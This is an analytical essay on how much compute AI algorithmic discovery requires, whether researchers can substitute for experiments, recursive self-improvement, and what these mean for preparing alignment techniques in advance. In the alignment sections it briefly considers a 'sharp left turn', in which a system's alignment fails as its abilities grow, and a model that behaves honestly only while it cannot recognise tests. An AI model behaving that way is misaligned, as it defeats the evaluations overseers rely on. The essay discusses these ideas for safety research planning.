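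Finding a more efficient network may still have required larger machines. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the improvement to architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. Their figure of 44 times includes the compute used to train the chosen network, but not the compute used to train the rejected ones.

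## How much computing power does it take to discover an algorithm?

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much compute a better method saves, but not how much it took to find the method. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, thinks the most important discoveries took very little. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever points out that AlexNet used two GPUs. He says that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of 2017, which he compares to about two of today's. He also cites residual networks as an example, and argues that even OpenAI's o1 wasn't the most compute-heavy project in the world.

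Sutskever thinks a lack of compute used to hold the field back. He says people in the 1990s had good ideas but only had enough compute for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. In his view, computers are now large enough that researchers may not need the biggest ones to prove an idea, although more compute still helps a company build the best system. He has a financial interest in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals.

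Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A company with 50 promising ideas would still have to find out which ones keep working with more compute. Sutskever's examples also count processors instead of operations, but the same two GPUs that trained AlexNet could do one six-day training run in a year or sixty.

### What the published experiments used

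Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined a longer list of 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. All of them concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

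| Innovation | Year | Compute in published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among GPUs | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known |
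| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | Not known |

About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) would also have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

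The transformer fits Sutskever's description well. According to Barnett, all its published experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Even 64 of those GPUs would have had a lower combined rated speed than one H100.

Nine of the innovations used negligible compute. Most of these are ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check that the results are as good without training a whole model. But seven of the nine still needed hardware at least as fast as about five H100s, and one, a way to split a model across many GPUs, needed the equivalent of about 480. A laboratory with a single GPU couldn't have tested that method, even though it could have performed the same number of operations.

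The innovations that took little compute are also mostly older. Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, 18 used either negligible compute or less than 10²¹ FLOP, and none of those dates from 2024. Eight of the other 18 do, and seven of those eight used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the transformer used.

Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, but speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so researchers were also spending more on their experiments. If the trends continue until 2028, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is still 10 to 100 times less compute than the largest models used in 2025.

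Researchers may not have needed all this compute. Barnett found that those with faster hardware used more operations, and people with a large machine may run larger experiments than they need to. With less compute, they would probably run smaller trials and stop unpromising ones sooner.

### Failed trials and later tests

Barnett's totals leave out unsuccessful experiments that researchers didn't publish. The transformer's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is only about twelve times the compute used to train the smaller of its two main models, or about six days of running the eight GPUs. But the team tested many variants, so it probably used far more. In the earlier example in which one design in 1,000 works, failed trials multiplied the compute needed about a thousandfold.

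If unreported failures make every published total ten times too low, the number of innovations on Barnett's list that used less than 10²¹ FLOP falls from 18 to 14. If the totals are a hundred times too low, it falls to 11, including the nine that used negligible compute. Unreported failures would therefore weaken Barnett's conclusion without overturning it, unless they used much more compute than that. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about how much compute their failed trials took, which would help estimate the undercount.

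Testing a result at larger scale can also take more compute than the original experiments. Barnett puts the experiments behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Chinchilla to check those laws took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate, more than five times Barnett's total, so his total can't include that run. A laboratory with only enough compute for the original experiments would have found the scaling laws, but would have had much less reason to trust them for a large model.

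Barnett's list also counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation. For the transformer, this leaves out the compute used in earlier work on attention and residual connections, which it depended on. The list also covers only pretraining, so it can't be used to test Sutskever's claim about o1. DeepSeek's first attempts at training a model to reason failed on its smaller models, which suggests that experiments using little compute may be less reliable for reasoning training.

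### Do the largest gains need large experiments?

Counting every innovation equally would understate the compute needed for discovery if small experiments revealed only small improvements. Sanderson and colleagues classify seven innovations in language models by whether their benefits depend on compute, and estimate the gain from each using published results.

Four of the algorithms are classed as compute-dependent. The transformer has the largest estimated gain, at 20 to 50 times, followed by mixture-of-experts at 7 to 11 times. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, has an estimated gain of 4.8 to 7 times. Multi-query attention, in which the parallel attention calculations share one set of keys and values, gives no gain in training, but the finished model needs less memory and generates text much faster.

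The three compute-independent innovations have smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a steady range, and rotary position embedding, a newer way to mark word order, each give a gain of about 1.7 times. FlashAttention makes training two to four times faster by moving less data around the GPU, though it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the seven on small language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given error. A gain below 1 means the model needed more compute with the method than without it.

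| Method | Class | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

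Multi-query and sparse attention harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But neither helped at either size, so the test supports only the first half of the predicted pattern. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank, from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in one about twice as large. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the gains would level off or disappear.

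The figures for sparse attention in the larger model are inconsistent. The model reached an error of 3.42 with sparse attention, compared with 3.54 unmodified. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches the unmodified model's final error within the 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports a gain of 0.96. So it is unclear how much sparse attention helped at that size.

The experiments left out the transformer and mixture-of-experts, which account for most of the estimated gains. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. Josephson argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test these advances, so a laboratory with little compute would miss most of the progress.

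The transformer is a poor example of this. Its advantage may grow with scale, and people needed large runs to learn how big it was, but they could tell without them that the transformer was better. Even the smaller of the original models beat earlier translation systems, and an H100 running at 40% of its top speed could train it in a little over two hours. The later comparison with LSTMs found a clear advantage using far less compute than that.

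Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can now do fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Such an experiment can reveal a compute-dependent advance without training a model nearly as large as the laboratory's largest. If so, Sutskever and Josephson disagree less than it seems, because hundreds of H100s would be far fewer processors than the largest runs use but far more than most universities have.

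### Can researchers replace experiments?

A laboratory that is short of compute might make up for it by hiring more or better researchers. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of each, gives them equal weight and makes one unit of progress a year. It then gets more labour, L, but no more compute, K. Economists often write its new rate of progress as

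progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula doesn't work directly when σ is exactly 0 or 1, but values very close to these give the results in the table.

| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can't more than double the laboratory's progress, because they run out of experiments to design and interpret. If σ is 2.58, they can keep finding ways to make progress without more compute. The difference in progress between the two cases is modest with ten times the labour but enormous with a thousand times, which is why people who expect AI systems to do research care about σ.

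Whitfill and Wu derived both estimates, 2.58 for raw operations and practically zero for near-frontier experiments, from the same data on four companies. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as you would expect if cheap compute could replace expensive staff. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies appear to have spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, which makes sense if their researchers couldn't do without it.

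The result for near-frontier experiments barely changed in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The other result, a σ of 2.58, was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make labour and compute complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other. If the model that gave 2.58 had been right, σ should also have stayed about the same when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, but it didn't.

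Both estimates also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That ratio came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but in Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs were by far the smaller part. The reports may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

A near-frontier experiment can also be smaller than the frontier model. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but assume the saving in compute stays constant. Researchers who got better at extrapolating would relieve a shortage of compute even if σ were zero, so part of the disagreement about substitution is about how well small experiments predict large ones.

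A direct experiment would be more convincing than either estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Replacing some of the people with AI agents would be cheaper. Asking managers how much faster they could go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still.

### What if compute grew more slowly?

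If experiments are the limit, a slowdown in compute should slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the size of the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI progress by METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. An agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. The best agents' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

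In the model, algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For this rate to stay constant, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. Algorithmic efficiency therefore ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

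The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Under this estimate, doubling both experimental and training compute would eventually raise effective compute by a factor of about 3.9. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, so the time horizon would rise by a factor of about 1.85. On a logarithmic scale, almost half of this gain would come from better algorithms made possible by the additional experiments.

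They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. An AI agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the old trend continued. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

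But the model assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so these forecasts can't be evidence for that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues tested another part of the model. Within two families of language models that shared the same algorithms, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This result isn't evidence about how experiments lead to better algorithms.

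Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. However, the calculation fixes σ at 1 and doesn't include AI systems that do research.

### When AI systems do the research

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which could then find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, estimates how strong this feedback loop would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in compute or human staff. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

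Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They also assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute, and each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

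Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers clearly more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to grow as models become more useful for research.

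The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is very uncertain. It would fall to about 7% if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, as Anson Ho guessed, instead of three times, and everything else stayed the same. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms became only 2.1 times as efficient each year, as the experiments with LSTMs suggest, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore doesn't show whether the loop is already strong enough.

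It also can't show how long an acceleration would last. More capable AI systems add labour but not chips. If labour and experiments are strong complements, each further gain in capability will help less as the AI researchers wait for experiments to finish. The loop might then run fast for a while and slow down, unless the AI systems also learn to get more out of each experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure that skill with TasteVal, the test in which Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much. The saving in compute is about as large as 11 months' growth in the compute that Barnett found researchers using for innovations.

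Jaffe and Sherburn compare the GPU-hours a model and an expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If an expert took 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

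These trends are compatible because scores tend to rise more slowly as a project goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and a model scores 0.1 higher at each point. The model reaches 1.0 in half the time, so it is twice as efficient, but its final score is only 10% higher. A large saving in compute may therefore come with a fairly small improvement in the result. The saving matters a lot if the aim is to reach a known level with less compute, but less if the aim is to find something a human expert would never have reached.

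The test also covers only small experiments. Forty hours on an H100 allow at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is more than all the transformer's published experiments used. But DeepSeek's published experiments on multi-head latent attention, a 2024 method that reduces the memory attention needs, used about a thousand times as much. A model that chooses well among hour-long trials may be worse at deciding which idea to test for a month on a large cluster. The tasks were also designed to be easy to score and to give quick feedback.

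Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI development might speed up. This raised the forecast probability of runaway progress through better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%, and moved the middle estimate for the arrival of AI far beyond human ability from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the results carry over to research at leading laboratories and that the past year's trend continues.

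Research judgement involves more than choosing the next experiment on a set problem. Anthropic built TASTE, a test of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its answers on about 77% of the 92 pairs, and AI models did worse. But a reply to a reader's question confirmed that the researchers had discussed and adjusted their judgements, which the models couldn't do, and had agreed better than chance only after that. The models are therefore being compared with a standard that people reached through discussion. Nobody knows whether the better-rated proposals would have produced better results.

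Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the decisions of AI systems and people in real AI research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This lead over people is modest, but a laboratory can run many copies of a model.

### Where laboratories' compute goes

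Companies' spending suggests that they don't yet think good judgement can replace large numbers of experiments. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a similar split for the OLMo 3 family of open models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, compared with about $2.7 billion on running its models for users.

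Followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai gain less by learning from the leaders than you might expect. Epoch AI points out that even if a company already knew how to reproduce a rival's new method, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. In practice, it first has to find out what works. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that discovering a method takes little computing power and only using it takes a lot.

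Patel made a similar point to Sutskever, saying that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever answered that a large company divides its compute among many products and kinds of data, so a small company with one line of research can keep up on that line. This is plausible for the first tests of an idea. If OpenAI split $5 billion a year among ten programmes, each would get $500 million, which a company with $3 billion could match for several years. But OpenAI could move the whole budget to one programme as soon as that programme looked promising.

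The gap may be widening. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Much of that will go to serving users, and no public figures show how much is left for experiments.

AI systems that do research now use the same chips as the experiments they propose, so a laboratory that gives more chips to one has fewer left for the other, unless it buys more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how any laboratory divides its research budget between running AI researchers and running experiments.

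## What would each pattern mean for preparing alignment techniques in advance?

The more alignment researchers can find out about a future AI system, the earlier they can start work on the alignment techniques it will need. If its methods have already been published, researchers can study them now, but if the methods will come out of experiments that nobody can yet afford, researchers have to prepare for something they can't examine.

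### If future systems use shelved algorithms

The case for starting now depends on powerful future systems using methods that are already published. The history of language models only partly supports this. LSTM networks needed few new parts, but mixture-of-experts became useful only after researchers changed it substantially. Someone who had studied the 1991 mixture-of-experts paper closely would have learned nothing about models in which most experts are idle for any given input.

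The case also depends on people being able to learn about a method's dangers before they can run it at full size. They can work out some of its properties on paper and train small versions, but a small version may not show the behavior they are worried about. For instance, DeepSeek's smaller models showed little of the self-checking that its larger ones developed.

Finally, techniques that work on the small version have to keep working on the large one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that they will. In a 2022 review of alignment proposals, he describes a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the properties that kept it aligned do not. He compares the problem to scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. Researchers might use the scans to explain vision and hunger well for millions of years, then find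 that their methods fail when one species invents language and abstract mathematics.

One reply is that every step of training teaches a system a little about what its developers want as well as how to get it, so ability and alignment should improve together. Soares answers that much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks instead of genes, and that an AI system might also gain abilities from outside its training. He states this as an expectation and doesn't argue for it in full. Even if he is right about the most capable systems, a technique that keeps working through part of the increase in scale would still give researchers a starting point.

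### Five years' notice

Suppose a known method needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year. After t years, the largest run uses 4^t times as much compute as today's, so the method becomes feasible when 4^t = 1,000. That gives t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4, or about five years.

| What happens | Increase needed | Growth per year | Notice |
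|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 1,000 | 4 | 5.0 years |
| Growth slows to twofold a year | 1,000 | 2 | 10.0 years |
| The method also needs three times less compute each year | 1,000 | 12 | 2.8 years |
| One company spends ten times more than the trend | 100 | 4 | 3.3 years |
| The method improves and the company overspends | 100 | 12 | 1.9 years |

Researchers who count on five years could therefore have less than two. The factor of 1,000 is also a guess, extrapolated from small runs. A tenfold error in it would move the date about 20 months either way.

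The last part of the notice is the most useful, because researchers can run larger tests by then. Four years before the method can be run at full size, the largest possible test is 1/256 of that size, and one year before, it is a quarter. If a dangerous behaviour appears only above a tenth of full size, researchers will have about 20 months to study it, however long ago the method was published.

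Researchers also have to understand the methods they are studying. In a discussion of Soares's *a note about differential technological development*, one commenter argues that a key variable is the time between understanding the basic shape of the methods that lead to human-level AI and the arrival of AI far beyond human level. The commenter guesses that each doubling of this time could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another participant expects the time to be negative, because people will probably build such a system before they understand what it consists of. As an extreme example, a genetic algorithm might produce a system whose parts nobody could explain.

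### Nobody knows which idea will matter

The main objection to preparing for shelved algorithms is that nobody knows which one to prepare for. A shelved algorithm looks bad on current machines, which is why people shelved it. Studying today's best systems therefore won't help much if a shelved algorithm replaces them.

If a small organisation had set out in 2010 to align scaled-up versions of that year's leading AI systems, most of its technical results would soon have been obsolete, because neural networks overtook those systems in image recognition two years later. It might still have left something useful, such as a dataset of human preferences, or attracted talented people who then switched to neural networks. It might equally have been ridiculed along with its chosen method. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation were already 21 years old in 2010, but the organisation would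 have needed an unfashionable opinion to choose them.

Paul Christiano, who later proposed the chess matches between old and new programs, argued in 2016 that researchers should make such a bet anyway. He wanted them to work on "prosaic" AI, meaning systems that can do what people do but are built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. They would use roughly the learning methods people already had, with much more compute. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought someone in 1990 could reasonably have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

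Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers could lose by not knowing the details. If they put all their effort into a design with a 10% chance of being the right one, a tenth of their work will be useful on average. Knowing the right design in advance would make all of it useful, so their work would be at most ten times as useful. If half of the work would apply to any design, 55% is useful on average, and knowing the right design would make it only 1.8 times as useful.

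This is reassuring if there are only a few broad possibilities, as Christiano expected. If there are 200 equally likely ideas and no work carries over between them, the limit is a factor of 200. How reassuring it is therefore depends a lot on how much alignment work is specific to one method. Christiano thought the proposals of 2016 depended only weakly on details such as a network's layout or optimiser, partly because they were still so far from anything a programmer could implement.

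He didn't expect waiting to help much either. Having the finished system to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but he doubted it would tell them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand. And if aligning prosaic AI turned out to be impossible, people would need to know early, because they would have to agree not to build it.

A decade later, the bet on learning methods and scale looks right. The transformer came out a year after Christiano wrote, so nobody could have studied its exact design, but it is a neural network trained by backpropagation. Neural networks were already the leading approach by 2016, which made them the easiest type of old method waiting for hardware to prepare for. The argument is much less useful for preparing for methods that are still out of favour.

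### When unused notice becomes an overhang

If everyone overlooks the right idea, unused hardware accumulates during the years when they could have prepared. Anders Sandberg describes the consequences in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), based on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the limit, the first project to reach human-level AI will probably use nearly all the compute it can afford, and can add copies of the AI only as hardware improves. If ideas are the limit, the project will have spare hardware and can run many copies at once.

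With compute growing fourfold a year, a project that needs its whole machine to run one copy of an AI system can run four copies a year later. But if the idea arrives five years after the hardware was ready, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day. Sandberg feared that such a breakthrough would leave little time to make the systems safe and give companies strong reasons to cut corners to be first. The breakthrough would also follow years of disappointing results, so few people would have kept preparing for it.

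Progress should be more gradual when it is limited by the compute needed for experiments. Each increase in compute allows another round of trials, and laboratories adopt improvements as they find them, so people can watch abilities improve and test techniques on each new system. However, Sandberg lists designing and running experiments among the steps that extra researchers can't speed up much. If people's time is scarcer than compute, hardware can get ahead of ideas during a long search, just as it does while a known idea goes unused. Outsiders also can't see gradual progress inside a company unless the company tells them about it.

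Even a project limited by hardware may soon be able to run many copies of its AI system. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to a book Soares co-wrote, points out that chips become free to run a system once they have finished training it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in three months. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the same chips could generate 30 trillion tokens over the next three months, enough for roughly 39,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second each. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower but still large.

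This weakens the argument that companies should build AI quickly to prevent an overhang. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that argument in 2023 but then set about building far more computing hardware. The supplement treats this as evidence that the argument was an excuse. Moving faster also takes time away from alignment research now. If it loses a year now and gains six months later, the later research must be twice as productive to make up for the loss. It might be, because researchers would have more capable systems to study, but that isn't obvious.

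The same worry comes up in debates about pausing AI development, since hardware might keep improving during a pause. Heninger searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for a case where an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and large gains resumed only in 1963, when the first jet-powered car set a record. Two years of fast progress followed, but speeds never quite returned to the old trend.

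Heninger suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely, and investors and talented people move elsewhere in the meantime. A ban on AI would also reduce the demand that pays for better chips.

None of these reasons applies when people neglect an idea while the rest of the industry grows. Heninger deliberately set aside pauses with technical causes, but one of those, in optical cables, looks more like a shelved algorithm. Progress stalled because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, then quickly returned to its earlier trend. The search is therefore better evidence about pauses than about neglected ideas.

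*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that some people use overhangs to argue that a pause would do harm overall, and others only that it would help less than it seems to. An overhang that used up half of the time gained by a pause would support only the weaker claim.

### If the methods don't exist yet

The argument against early preparation assumes that finding the decisive methods will take experiments nobody can currently afford. Barnett's figures are evidence against this for many past innovations, since about half needed no more than eight H100s. An alignment team could look for the next such method itself and study it early, but doing so would speed up the development it was trying to prepare for.

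Developers can partly prepare for an unknown method, because they can test how a system behaves without knowing how it works inside. They can't prepare techniques that depend on the system's internal design. Taylor et al. (2016) say that a useful solution must also apply to machine-learning systems far more capable than today's. They reject solutions that work only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. A behavioural test would fail this standard if the model behaved honestly only while it couldn't recognise tests.

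The argument also depends on a short delay between discovery and use. A laboratory that found a method through a long search already has far more compute than one run requires, so it doesn't have to wait for better chips. It still has to scale the method up, which takes months and produces smaller versions first. Those months help alignment researchers inside the laboratory but may not help anyone else if it keeps the discovery secret.

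If these premises hold, researchers can work on ideas that carry over between methods or prepare to work very fast once a new method appears.

Theorists hope to find ideas that carry over to new kinds of system. John Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, which depends more on the structure of the world than on the design of any particular mind. Understanding that format might let someone find a concept inside a system of any design and direct the system towards it. Soares thinks that this proposal, unlike most of those he reviews, addresses the central problem, though he doubts it will succeed. He suggests an easier test than full alignment, which is to make a system that turns as much matter as possible into diamond and keeps doing so as it becomes more capable. Diamond is easier to define than truthfulness, because it is just carbon atoms in a regular lattice, but he thinks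 people have basically no idea how to make even a system with this goal.

Theory has a poor record of predicting how neural networks behave. For example, it predicted the wrong exponents for scaling laws. A commenter on Soares's note says more generally that people reason badly from first principles when they get no feedback from reality. A theory that applies to every method is also hard to test on existing methods, because success on one is little evidence that it works for the rest.

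### Research that more people can't speed up

Even so, theory may have to start early because it takes so long. Soares illustrates this in *a note about differential technological development* with an alignment project that needs 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Work that brings AI two years closer makes the project fail, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel part.

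Soares thinks observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. In his view, mathematics and physics sometimes have to train a new generation on flawed concepts before someone can replace those concepts. He has also noticed that the most ambitious newcomers to alignment tend to start their own line of research, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time.

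This matters most if new methods arrive late and come into use quickly. Thousands of people could join the field then, but they could do only the parallel work. Any serial work would have to be finished already, without knowledge of the method. This is probably the best argument for the kind of theory Wentworth and others work on.

But the conclusion depends on the example's invented numbers. If the longest piece took five years instead of 25, bringing AI two years closer would do far less damage. A commenter objects that Soares takes all his examples from theoretical fields, and that engineering sped up greatly in wartime. The reply is that engineers can work in parallel once they know what they are trying to build, and alignment hasn't reached that stage. Another commenter thinks a practical craft might be good enough to align systems at about human level, which could then help with the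 next generation. In that case, nobody would need a complete theory before the first powerful systems arrived.

### Dividing effort between early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015) reports in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that Toby Ord, in an article on the timing of labour, mostly favoured starting with work that makes later work more effective, such as choosing a direction and bringing more people into the field. Work on the problem itself would mostly come later, when people know more about it.

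Cotton-Barratt adds a reason to do some of that direct work immediately. If AI arrives soon, only people working now can help, while many others will have time to help if it arrives late. For a problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra year of work then raises that chance ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

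Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median answers, the early case was only 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But they judged that current work would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one.

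The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The five estimates of the difference in resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 instead of 10 reverses the conclusion. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the late case was about one and a half times as valuable.

The two accounts of AI progress suggest different work depending on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes soon, it will probably use methods close to existing ones, as Christiano also argued, so direct work on current systems makes sense. If it comes in 20 years, researchers will have had far more time to find different methods through experiments, which favours theory and training new researchers.

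Ord's own view in 2026 is along these lines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century away. He recommends hedging against an early arrival, but points out that there were no transformers or large language models nine years before he wrote. For the later part of his range, he is less keen on approaches tailored to current systems and more open to ones that wouldn't work today. He lists work that could be useful if there is time, such as foundational research and founding new fields.

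### Automating alignment research

To speed up alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay for building AI systems that can safely do it at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that this is no harder than aligning a system far beyond human ability, because such a system, once aligned, could safely do the research too. If people could eventually align that system alone, they could probably do it sooner with the help of expert-level AI.

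This plan doesn't require anyone to guess the next method. The AI researchers could be built with an older method that people had had time to study, and could investigate the new one when it appeared. But somebody has to align those AI researchers first, and the researchers have to be good enough to understand the new system. A sudden jump in abilities, as in an overhang, would make it less likely that they could understand it.

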